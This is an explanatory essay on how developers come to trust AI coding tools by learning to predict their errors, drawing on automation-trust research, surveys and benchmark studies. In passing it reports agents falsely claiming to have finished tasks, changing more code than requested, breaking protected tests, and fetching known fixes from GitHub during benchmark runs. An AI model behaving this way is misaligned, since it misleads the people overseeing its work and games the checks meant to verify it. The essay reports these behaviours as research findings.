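# Trust in AI coding tools as predictability: how long users take to learn what a model will do

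## What does it mean to trust a coding tool because you can predict it?

AI coding tools are programs, built on large language models, that write, change and explain software. A developer can come to rely on one because its output is usually right, or because they can predict what it will do and where it will go wrong. Learning to predict a tool takes time, since developers do it mostly by working with that particular tool.

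The tools take three main forms. Line completion suggests the next few words or lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts them with a keystroke. A chat assistant takes a request in ordinary language and responds with an explanation and code for the developer to copy or adapt. A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps, pausing for permission along the way unless the developer has switched on a setting called auto-approve. Developers have more to predict with an agent than with line completion, including which files it will touch, which commands it will run and whether it will stop when it gets stuck.

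Suppose a developer at an online shop has to fix a checkout bug that charges for delivery twice whenever a customer changes their address. They give the same bug report to two coding agents, and both produce a working fix. The developer has used the first agent every day for six months. They expect it to find the duplicated charge, add a test, and tidy some neighbouring code that nobody asked it to touch. They also know it handles time zones poorly, but that doesn't matter for this bug. So they skim the fix and read closely only where the agent is likely to have strayed from the task. They installed the second agent this morning. It has higher published test scores and may well be the better tool, but they don't know what kinds of mistakes it makes, so they read every line.

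The two agents are equally correct on this bug, but the developer is in a very different position with each. To describe the difference, we need several terms that people don't distinguish in everyday talk about "trust".

| Term | Meaning | How a study can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: the user's expectation that the tool will serve their goal when they cannot be sure of it | Ask the user |
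| Reliance | A behaviour: using the tool's output, or letting it act, with less checking than the user could do | Record what the user accepts, skips or lets run |
| Correctness | How often the tool's output does what the user asked | Test and review the output |
| Predictability | How well a given user can say in advance what the tool will do, including where it will fail | Estimate it from the user's forecasts |
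| Perceived predictability | The user's own report that they know what the tool will do | Ask the user |
| Forecasting skill | How accurate the user's predictions prove | Collect predictions first, then compare them with what the tool did |

Predictability depends on both the user and the tool. An agent that one developer predicts easily may baffle a colleague who joined last week. Perceived predictability is the term that needs the most care, because users can be wrong about how well they predict a tool. After six months of daily use, a developer might feel strongly that they know the agent but be only modestly able to predict what it will do. A survey item about knowing what GitHub Copilot will do next measures only that feeling.

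### From couples to machines

Predictability came into the study of trust through research on couples. In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed established couples and divided trust into three parts. Predictability depends on how consistent a partner's specific acts have been. Dependability concerns the partner's character. Faith is a feeling of security, going beyond the evidence, about situations the couple has not yet faced. In this model, people first watch what a partner does, then draw conclusions about what the partner is like, and eventually feel confident about the unknown.

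Even this study measured perceived predictability. Its questionnaire has seventeen statements, five of them on predictability. One, in the version on the survey site PsyToolkit, reads "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner." Someone can agree with that statement without being able to forecast correctly what their partner will do next week. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, written forty years later, Rempel calls the study seriously under-powered, meaning that it had too few participants for firm conclusions, and treats its results as preliminary.

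Rempel also distinguishes distrust from low trust, which a simple scale from "no trust" to "full trust" would merge. Distrust means confidently expecting a bad outcome, while low trust means not knowing whether the outcome will be good or bad. The developer in the example distrusts the familiar agent with time zones and can plan around that by writing time zone code by hand. They don't know what to expect from the new agent, so they can only check everything it does.

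Muir, who studied how people supervise automatic machinery, applied the model to machines in 1994. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes how Muir combined the three parts of trust, in a nine-cell grid, with three expectations from the sociologist Bernard Barber: that the natural and social order will persist, that others will be competent, and that they will meet their responsibilities. Competence at the level of acts means that the machine behaves predictably. At the level of character, it means that the machine is dependable by nature, and at the level of faith, that it will remain so. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the same order as trust between people, starting with predictability.

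Muir defines predictability narrowly, as the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. A tool is easier to predict if it does the same thing whenever the user sets the same task. But a newcomer cannot predict even a perfectly consistent tool, and an experienced user may know that an inconsistent one gets a certain kind of job wrong about one time in three.

### An order that did not hold

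Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the model in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the plant's pump on automatic or control it by hand, and they rated their trust as they worked. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered the ratings, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less. With a few exceptions, their trust changed very little with experience.

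Trust also developed in the reverse of the expected order. According to Lee's account of the experiment, faith best predicted operators' overall trust at the start, then dependability, and predictability only at the end. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people come to trust a machine by learning to predict it, since the operators seem to have trusted the machine before they learned what it would do.

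Lee and See offer an explanation in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definition of trust most later work on machines has adopted. The operators had received a written description of the automation's purpose but had no record of its performance, so they based their initial trust on its purpose. Lee and See conclude that trust in automation depends on the available information and doesn't develop in a fixed series of stages. Developers are often in the same position on their first day with a new coding agent. They have the vendor's announcement, some test scores and perhaps a colleague's recommendation, but they can't tell from these what the agent will do to their own code.

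Instead of stages, Lee and See describe three kinds of information that trust can be based on. Performance is what the automation does, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. They list predictability under performance, with reliability and ability, though they put one author's "predictability" under process in their table of earlier studies. The placement matters for coding tools because a user who can predict a tool only from its record won't know what to expect on a new kind of task, while a user who has some understanding of how the tool works may be able to reason about it.

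Replications have not supported the reversed order well either. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports one in which Jieun Lee, who is not the Lee of Lee and See, rebuilt the simulated pasteurisation plant and tested twelve male students in Japan. Three were excluded from the analysis because their plants crashed. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points examined, from the first use of the automatic pump onwards. At that first point it accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in trust, against 42 percent for predictability and 45 percent for faith. Responsibility was a stronger basis for trust than competence in eight of the nine test conditions, which also differed from the original result. In a further replication with engineering students, reported in Lee's thesis, dependability was again the best predictor at most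 points, but faith was ahead once, after the last training session.

These regressions cover only nine or ten people, whose ratings of predictability and dependability were at times so closely correlated that it was hard to separate their effects. Use of the pump also differed between studies. Students in the first replication left it on automatic for about 64 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in the original. This evidence is too weak to establish a new order. Still, Muir predicted that predictability would matter most at the start, and none of the three pasteurisation studies found that. The findings also rest on what operators said about the pump. Lee recorded ratings, production scores and use of the automatic mode, but no forecasts of what the pump would do.

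### Faults that people can plan for

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a predictable fault damages trust less than an unpredictable one. Lee and See report from earlier experiments that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large fault of constant size. Operators could find a way to control the plant despite a constant error, and their trust could then grow even though the error remained. People also relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

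Lee's replication partly fits this. Average trust was about 83 when the pump's display was accurate and 75 when the display was wrong by a varying amount, while a constant display error made no reliable difference. Errors in the pump itself, constant or varying, had no clear effect on overall trust. A coding analogy would be an agent that never updates the documentation. This makes it less correct, but a developer who knows about the omission can fix it in a minute.

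Knowing such habits involves more than having the right overall level of trust. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trusting a tool beyond its capabilities leads to misuse, and trusting it too little leads to disuse. They also describe specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole.

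Knowing which tasks a tool will fail is more useful than knowing only how often it fails. If a tool gets 80 of 100 tasks right, a developer who gives every task an 80 percent chance of success has the average exactly right but doesn't know which 20 will fail. A second developer may estimate the average no better, but knows that nearly all the failures involve time zones and database changes, and so can hand over the other tasks and check the results lightly. This developer has learned part of the tool's error boundary, the line between the tasks it gets right and those it gets wrong.

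### Why accepting a suggestion shows so little

Software researchers have mostly not built on this older work. *Rethinking Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,670 papers published from 2022 to 2024 in five leading software engineering conferences and journals. Of these, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one referred to an established model. By contrast, 20 of the 24 information systems papers it examined built on such a model. Information systems researchers usually start from the 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. In their model, trust depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Predictability is not on their list, but later work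 in information systems describes a "knowledge-based trust" that arises once a person knows the other party well enough to predict it.

Baltes and colleagues object most to treating trust as the probability that a developer accepts a suggestion. Some articles on AI assistants do this, including work with co-authors from companies that sell them. They do not say how many. Acceptance is a behaviour that depends on time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake as well as on trust. Even if acceptance did track trust, it would not show whether the trust was deserved.

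Acceptance is an even weaker sign of predictability, because a developer accepts a suggestion after seeing it, and a prediction has to come before. Two developers could each accept 30 completions out of 100, even if one could have said beforehand roughly which 30 would be usable and the other was surprised by most of them and judged each on its merits. A rising acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that the tool has improved, that the developer has stopped reading carefully, or that the developer has learned where the tool fails and no longer asks for help there. Only the last of these is a gain in predictability, and to detect it a researcher would have to collect developers' forecasts before the output appeared.

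Baltes and colleagues also relay a more basic doubt about whether "trust" is the right word here. Many philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something extra, often the possibility of betrayal, and software has no motives to betray anyone. Some add that a person who monitors another is not trusting them. On that view, the developer with the familiar agent relies on it intelligently but does not trust it. Other philosophers have adapted their theories to cover machines. Lee and See avoid most of this dispute by defining trust as an attitude about whether an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, and they note that a machine at least embodies its designers' intentions. Their definition is more useful for studying developers because it lets researchers measure the attitude, the behaviour and the accuracy of the user's expectations separately. The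 philosophers' distinction between trust that happens to be at the right level and trust that rests on good evidence also applies to coding tools. A developer whose confidence in a new agent is correct by luck has only the first kind.

### Minutes or months

"Time to trust" can mean two different lengths of time. The shorter is what Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, proposes to measure as Trust Calibration Time, the time and effort a developer needs to reach an informed judgement about one AI-generated suggestion. It runs from when the suggestion and its explanation appear until the developer accepts, modifies or rejects the suggestion. In between, the developer may read the explanation, check its assumptions, run tests and compare alternatives.

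Melo illustrates the measure with a payment service in which some refunds fail. An AI tool proposes a patch and lists one assumption for the developer to confirm, that every legitimate request includes a payer's identifier. Spending several minutes confirming this makes the developer's Trust Calibration Time long, but the time is well used. A developer who quickly accepts a patch that breaks the project's rules for handling money has a short time but trusts the tool too much. Melo therefore does not want teams simply to reduce the time, and would consider it alongside the quality of the decision. The scenario and its values are hypothetical, and Melo has not yet tested the proposed measure on developers.

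The longer of the two times is the weeks or months a developer takes to learn what to expect from a tool. Over that period they build a mental model of how the tool behaves, which they bring to every later task. The two times are connected because a developer with a good mental model can check the tool's output faster. But review times also fall when people get bored or careless, so a falling Trust Calibration Time would not by itself show that developers had learned to predict the tool.

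Research on automation does have one way of putting a number on how quickly trust moves. Lee and See describe an analysis in which operators' trust followed a first-order differential equation. In its simplest form such an equation is

τ · dT/dt = C − T

where T is the operator's trust, C is the level that the machine's current performance would justify, and τ is a time constant. The larger τ is, the more slowly trust closes the gap. After a lasting change in performance, trust moves fastest at first and covers about 63 percent of the distance in a time τ. The original analysis accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance. The equation describes an attitude catching up with performance, however, and T can settle at the right level while the operator still has no idea when the next fault will come.

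Learning the tool is slower partly because it depends on use. Lee and See point out that people can observe automation that carries out actions only if they let it act. A developer who distrusts an agent and leaves it idle gets no new evidence about it, and one who trusts it and stops reading its changes gets very little. Either way, their expectations can settle long before they are accurate. Researchers measuring time to trust therefore have to specify which outcome they are timing. Stated trust might level off within days and checking habits within a month, while the developer's forecasts are still improving or have stopped improving while still poor.

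## How does predictability differ from correctness as a reason to rely on a tool?

Correctness and predictability save developers work in different ways. Choosing the tool that is right most often leaves them fewer errors to fix, while learning to foresee a tool's errors lets them skip most of the checking, because they know which tasks need it. Which saving is larger depends mainly on how long a check takes, how much harm an unnoticed error does, and how long the developer needs to learn the tool.

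### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks to hand over to an AI coding tool. Checking one task takes 6 minutes and fixing an error found that way takes another 20, while a missed error leads to 120 minutes of extra work later. Tool A gets 10 tasks wrong, and its errors are scattered, so the developer can't predict where they will be. Tool B gets 20 wrong, but all 20 fall within a recognisable group of 25 tasks, such as those involving time zones or database changes.

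| What the developer checks | Cost with tool A | Cost with tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
| Everything | 800 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Only the group of 25 tasks | Not possible, since A's errors have no such group | 550 minutes |

A is better for someone who has just installed both tools. Checking everything A produces is worthwhile, because each check takes 6 minutes and has a one in ten chance of saving 100, an average saving of 10 minutes. The total is 800 minutes, with 600 spent on checking and 200 on fixing. Checking everything B produces brings the total to 1,000 minutes, because there are twice as many errors to fix. But a developer who has learned B's error boundary spends only 150 minutes on checks and 400 on fixes, for a total of 550 minutes, 31 percent less than with A.

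The developer gets this advantage only after learning B's boundary. Until then they must check everything, so each task takes 10 minutes instead of the 8 it would take with A. Afterwards each task takes 5.5 minutes, which saves 2.5 minutes compared with A. If learning takes N tasks, the developer loses 2N minutes and needs another 0.8N tasks to recover them, for a total of 1.8N tasks. Someone who learns the boundary in 50 tasks recovers the lost time by task 90, and someone who needs 500 recovers it by task 900, provided that no model update moves the boundary in the meantime.

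The result also depends on how long a check takes. If checks took no time, A would be the better choice, because its errors take 200 minutes to fix and B's take 400. Knowing B's boundary saves 75 checks, and that saving outweighs the 200 extra minutes of fixing once a check takes more than about 2.7 minutes. When a check takes more than 10 minutes, the developer loses less time by leaving A's output unchecked and accepting 1,200 minutes of damage. B still takes less time than that until a check takes 32 minutes.

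Errors are still undesirable. If A's 10 errors also fell within a recognisable group of 25 tasks, A would take 350 minutes, far less time than B. And a tool that gets every task wrong is perfectly predictable but useless, since the developer would have to do all the work. Predictability helps here only because it lets the developer tell which tasks the tool will get right and which it will get wrong.

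The developer's picture of B also has to be accurate. Suppose they believe all of B's errors fall within the group of 25, but some fall outside it. Each error outside the group goes unnoticed and adds 100 minutes to the total. With two such errors B takes 750 minutes, which is still less than A. With three it takes 850, and with five it takes 1,050, which is longer than if the developer had checked all of B's work. Developers who wrongly think they can predict a tool's errors can therefore lose more time than if they had assumed they couldn't.

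High enough correctness can also outweigh predictability. If A makes four errors or fewer in 100 tasks, the developer can leave its output unchecked and lose at most 480 minutes, which is less than with B. But this depends heavily on how much time each unnoticed error wastes. If it were 1,200 minutes instead of 120, even one unpredictable error per 100 tasks would make A take more time than B, because the developer would have to go back to checking everything.

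Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, reaches a similar result in a formal economic model. Gans places tasks along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its expected error is greatest in the middle of long gaps. The value of using it on a task x is

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

where σ²(x) is the expected squared error on that task and q is the amount of error the user can tolerate, which is high when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Doing without the AI is worth zero. A "blind" user knows only how good the AI is overall, so they should adopt it only if the average error across their tasks is no more than q. A "calibrated" user can see the error at each task and uses the AI only where it is low enough. The AI can therefore be valuable to the calibrated user even when the blind user is right to refuse it.

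Gans shows why an average score can mislead the blind user. If the gaps are alternately 2 and 8 units long, the average gap is 5 units, but 80 percent of tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average task sits in a gap of 6.8 units. Increasing the density of known points shrinks all the gaps but leaves them uneven. In the model, as long as the AI is too weak for blind use, improving it and learning where it works each makes the other more valuable. Once the AI is good enough for blind use, knowing its weak spots adds less and less, as happens when tool A gets down to four errors. The model is theoretical and includes no data on real users, but it shows that the result of the worked example doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen.

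### Three things to predict

The example deals only with whether the output will be right. A developer may also want to predict what the tool will do while it works and how much the results will vary between runs of the same task. Someone can be good at one of these predictions and bad at another. They might know that an agent will fix a bug but not how many files it will change, or that it always asks before deleting anything but not whether its code will work.

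People who use agents care a great deal about how the agents behave. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65 percent said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent said that it had changed more than they requested. Only about a third mentioned a risky command or a change to files that the agent should leave alone. Fifty-seven percent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 41 percent often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A developer who can't predict when an agent will make such a false claim can't use its final report to decide what to check.

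Agents also ask for permission to act, and Wu and colleagues point out that this demands a different kind of judgement from code review. A reviewer looks at finished code, while someone approving a command has to predict the effects of an action that may leave no trace in the code, such as reading a file of passwords. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That may be sensible for familiar, harmless actions, but the survey can't distinguish those cases from carelessness.

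When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, developers asked for more reliable work in 66 percent of the 175 usable answers. In 59 percent, they asked for limits on the agent's actions, a clearer view of them, or a way to undo them. The first two would make an agent's behavior easier to predict, while an undo button would make a wrong prediction less harmful. The survey collected developers' reports of their habits and wishes, but did not test whether they could predict what their agents would do.

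Variation between runs limits what users can learn about the other two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successful runs, p, and score the task as (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents could both succeed in 60 percent of runs but score very differently. An agent that solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time scores 1, while one that solves every task three times out of five scores 0.04. A user can learn which tasks the first agent fails, but only how often the second one fails. Knowing that might still prompt them to run the second agent several times and keep the best result.

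Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task, and found low consistency in all of them. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The tasks were general research and customer service, not programming, so the scores may not apply to coding agents. The researchers also use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success, which is different from how well a user can forecast what the agent will do.

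But their argument about who needs reliability applies directly to coding. They suggest that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because a person approves the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unfit to work unattended. By the same reasoning, a developer who switches on auto-approve needs better forecasts of what the tool will do than one who reads every change.

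### Learning where Marvin fails

Tool B is worth having only if people can learn where it goes wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much this learning depends on the pattern of the errors. Workers hired through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The objects appeared one at a time and differed in features such as colour, shape and size. An AI adviser named Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The worker saw the result after every choice.

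The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects for themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Accepting Marvin's advice was therefore a bet that it was right, unlike accepting a code suggestion. With p as the chance that Marvin is right, the bet gains more than it loses on average only if 4p − 16(1 − p) is above zero, so Marvin has to be right more than 80 percent of the time on objects of that kind.

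Marvin's errors followed different patterns for different groups of workers:

- **Simple:** Marvin was wrong about every object with one combination of features, such as red squares, and right about everything else.
- **Complex:** Marvin was wrong about two combinations, such as red squares and small circles.
- **Random:** the features only partly determined the errors. In two versions Marvin was always right outside the error region but wrong only 85 or 70 percent of the time inside it. In a third, Marvin was wrong 85 percent of the time inside the region and 15 percent of the time outside it.

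The researchers also varied how many features workers could see. Each condition had 25 workers, and they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't really playing.

As workers learned, their average earnings moved closer to those of an ideal player who knew Marvin's error boundary from the start. The researchers trace the progress of one worker, whose game had three visible features. Marvin was wrong about small circles. The worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to reject those, but then repeatedly made the same mistake with small blue ones. Eventually the worker rejected these too, made one more mistake on a red one, and only then realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of the mistakes came before round 45. The game lasted 100 rounds, according to Bansal (2021), *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that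 includes the same study. So even with feedback after every choice, this worker took almost half the game to learn a rule with just two conditions.

Workers scored higher in the second half of the game when Marvin's error boundary was simple than when it was complex. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because workers had more possible rules to consider. For a given number of features, scores were higher when the single combination that caused Marvin's errors was more specific.

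Randomness hurt workers' choices most when it affected both sides of the boundary. When Marvin was always right outside the error region, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time and approached 100 percent. When Marvin was also sometimes wrong outside it, the share stayed close to 50 percent. The payoffs probably account for part of this difference. Outside the region, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 4 cents when the advice was always right but only 1 cent when 15 percent of it was wrong. With the less reliable advice, even workers who knew the boundary perfectly would have gained little.

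Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different results for their users. They also suggest that giving up a little accuracy is often worthwhile if it makes errors easier to learn. That suggestion goes beyond their experiments, which did not compare a more accurate adviser whose errors were scattered with a less accurate one whose errors were predictable. They also discarded the lowest scorers, which may have made learning look easier than it was.

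Coding is harder in other respects, because a task in a real codebase doesn't come with a short list of visible features, and a developer may discover an error weeks later or never. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern of errors affects how well people can rely on a tool, but we can't convert its 45 rounds into days of using a coding agent. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

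### Can good tests replace prediction?

A developer with good tests might not need to predict what a tool will do, because they could run the tests, keep whatever passes and send back the rest. Bansal writes that people need to know when to trust an AI unless they can check its output efficiently and effectively. Some developers already trust only what they can verify.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, takes the idea furthest and argues that agents should take over most checking from people. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours reviewing code, and a change can wait more than a day for a response. Agents solve more than 80 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Monperrus thinks human review of agent-written code gives only an appearance of safety, since reviewers can't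 keep up with the volume and approve code because it looks right and passes the tests. In the worked example, handing the checks to tests and other agents would reduce the time the developer spends on them to well below 2.7 minutes, making tool A the better choice.

The paper draws on existing studies and has no new experiment, but its criticism of human review is fair. The worked example assumes that a 6-minute check finds every error, but real checks miss some. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 percent of developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

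Checking still takes a lot of work. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a "verification tax" that includes test runs, reviewers' time, security analysis, rework and the failures that checking misses. It cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which autonomous agents increased the number of code changes by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Checking is an obvious possible reason for the gap, though probably not the only one. Monperrus would take this as a reason to remove the human reviewer, but it is equally a reason to learn which changes need human review.

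Whether tests can take over depends on how many faults they miss. A correct change must pass the tests, but both *SWE-ABS* (2026) and *Decided or Open?* (2026) stress that passing doesn't make a change correct. Tests may never run the faulty code, or they may run it without checking the result closely enough. *SWE-ABS* introduced stronger tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. Stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests was tied to details of one particular solution and had to be revised or removed.

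Software maintainers are stricter still. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness (they accepted only 68 percent of human-written changes that the projects had adopted). They rejected some changes for style, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents may well do better.

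Agents can also write the tests. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 combinations of model and agent software write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on tens of thousands of solutions that the benchmarks' official tests had already classified as correct or wrong. The best combination wrote tests that reproduced the bug, accepted every correct solution and rejected every wrong one on only 9.21 percent of tasks. This standard is very demanding because each task had an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong solutions, and the researchers had left out the easiest tasks. The averages are more encouraging, as tests written with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 86 percent of wrong solutions and accepted 67 percent of correct ones.

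Those averages give a rough idea of what such tests would do for tool A. Suppose the tests take none of the developer's time, and the developer checks only the work that fails them. About 38 of the 100 tasks would fail, including all but one or two of the 10 errors. The total would be about 570 minutes, compared with 800 for checking everything and 550 for a developer who knows B's error boundary. Slightly better tests would put A ahead of B. But if an unnoticed error added 1,200 minutes instead of 120, relying on the tests would take about 2,100 minutes, and checking all of A's work by hand would be faster.

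Tests are therefore a good substitute for prediction where mistakes do little harm and a poor one where they do serious harm. Tests also examine the finished code, so they won't reveal that an agent read a file of passwords or deleted data on the way to a correct fix. Monperrus accepts part of this and would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, with reviewing agents calling in a person when uncertain. Monperrus also warns that a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code if both use the same model, and suggests using several independent reviewers. Someone would still have to decide, before knowing whether the code is right, which changes are routine enough to skip human review.

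## What makes a coding model's behaviour hard to learn?

Developers learn what a coding tool will do mainly by watching what it has done before. Past results are a good guide only if similar requests produce similar results, and with language models they often don't. Some of the variation is random, and some comes from differences in the input that a developer can't see or wouldn't think important.

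### Chance in the output

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. If `total` has a 70 percent chance of being the next variable name and `subtotal` has 20 percent, about one run in five will use `subtotal`, and the model then calculates all later tokens from text that includes that name. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that repeating an instruction gave code that differed in structure, in test output and in whether it worked.

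A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it draws the next one. In practice, the same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks.

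The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test, the fixed software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. This variation is therefore avoidable, but the provider has to make the change and accept slower responses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also affect the output, especially in models that reason at length before responding.

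The Feynman prompt wasn't about programming, but the same thing happens with code. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents in web development, includes two runs of the same model on 980 tasks at temperature zero. On 113 of the tasks (11.5 percent), one run passed and the other failed.

### What the model receives

Developers rarely give a tool the same input twice, and models can react to changes people consider trivial. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typos, synonyms and paraphrases in a request all changed the generated code, though it measured the code's structure and not whether the code still worked. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites a study in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions cut success rates by 20 to 40 percent. This drop is less surprising, since a human programmer would struggle with such descriptions too.

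Rewording a prompt can also improve the result. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 52 cases in which a small model got a problem wrong and then solved it after a change of wording. In seven, a new function name led the model to a different approach. In three, nothing about the new wording explained the improvement, which may have been luck. A developer who rewords a request and gets a better result can't easily tell whether the wording caused it, and may learn a trick that doesn't work.

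An agent's model receives more than the developer's request. Its input also includes built-in instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of files and the output of commands. If a developer types "Add a test for this" at the start of a session and again after an hour's work, the model receives a different input each time.

The software around a coding model, called a harness or scaffold, controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) changed how one harness handled long conversations. The new version shortened old tool results as the model's working memory filled up, and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With working memory deliberately kept small, the same model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43 with the original harness.

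Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters under ordinary conditions. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, puts the difference between harnesses at 20 percentage points or more for a single model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons rest on one run of each model and harness combination. They ran seven models in three popular harnesses and repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same agent changed the result on a median of 13 percent of tasks, and switching harness changed about as many. Much of what looks like an effect of the harness may therefore be chance.

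There were exceptions. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit a length limit, but it led one of them by 14 points with another model. The harness may also affect some behaviour more than it affects the success rate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gave agents chains of successive requests, the model GLM-5.3-Flash broke protected tests on 26 percent of chains in one harness and on 36 to 62 percent in three others. A developer who learns how a model behaves in one tool can't assume that it will behave the same way in another.

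Internet access can matter even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models could reach the web, and in 71 percent of attempts they fetched the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access. Someone who judged the agents by the early runs would have been badly misled about how well they programmed.

### Small differences over many steps

Line completion is easier to predict in this respect. ashtom (2025), in an essay on GitHub's Copilot tools, argues that many users can sense that a suggestion depends on the preceding code, and so can tell to some degree when suggestions will be useful. The essay offers no data, but its reasoning is plausible because suggestions are short and the developer can see much of what shapes them. Developers can still predict them only partly. In a study cited in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code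 Correctness*, rephrasing a code comment without changing its meaning altered Copilot's output in nearly half of cases.

An agent chooses which files to read and which commands to run, and each result becomes part of the input for the next step. The developer can't inspect that input in advance because most of it doesn't exist until the agent starts working. Two runs that differ slightly at the beginning can soon involve different files.

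In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how early runs of the same task diverge. They ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses and at two temperatures, repeating each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. With one of the agents, two runs had typically diverged by the fifth token at normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero.

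In one example, the agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a tool for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The example illustrates how a trivial difference can grow, but the choice of phrase may not have decided the outcome, since the runs could have diverged again at any later step.

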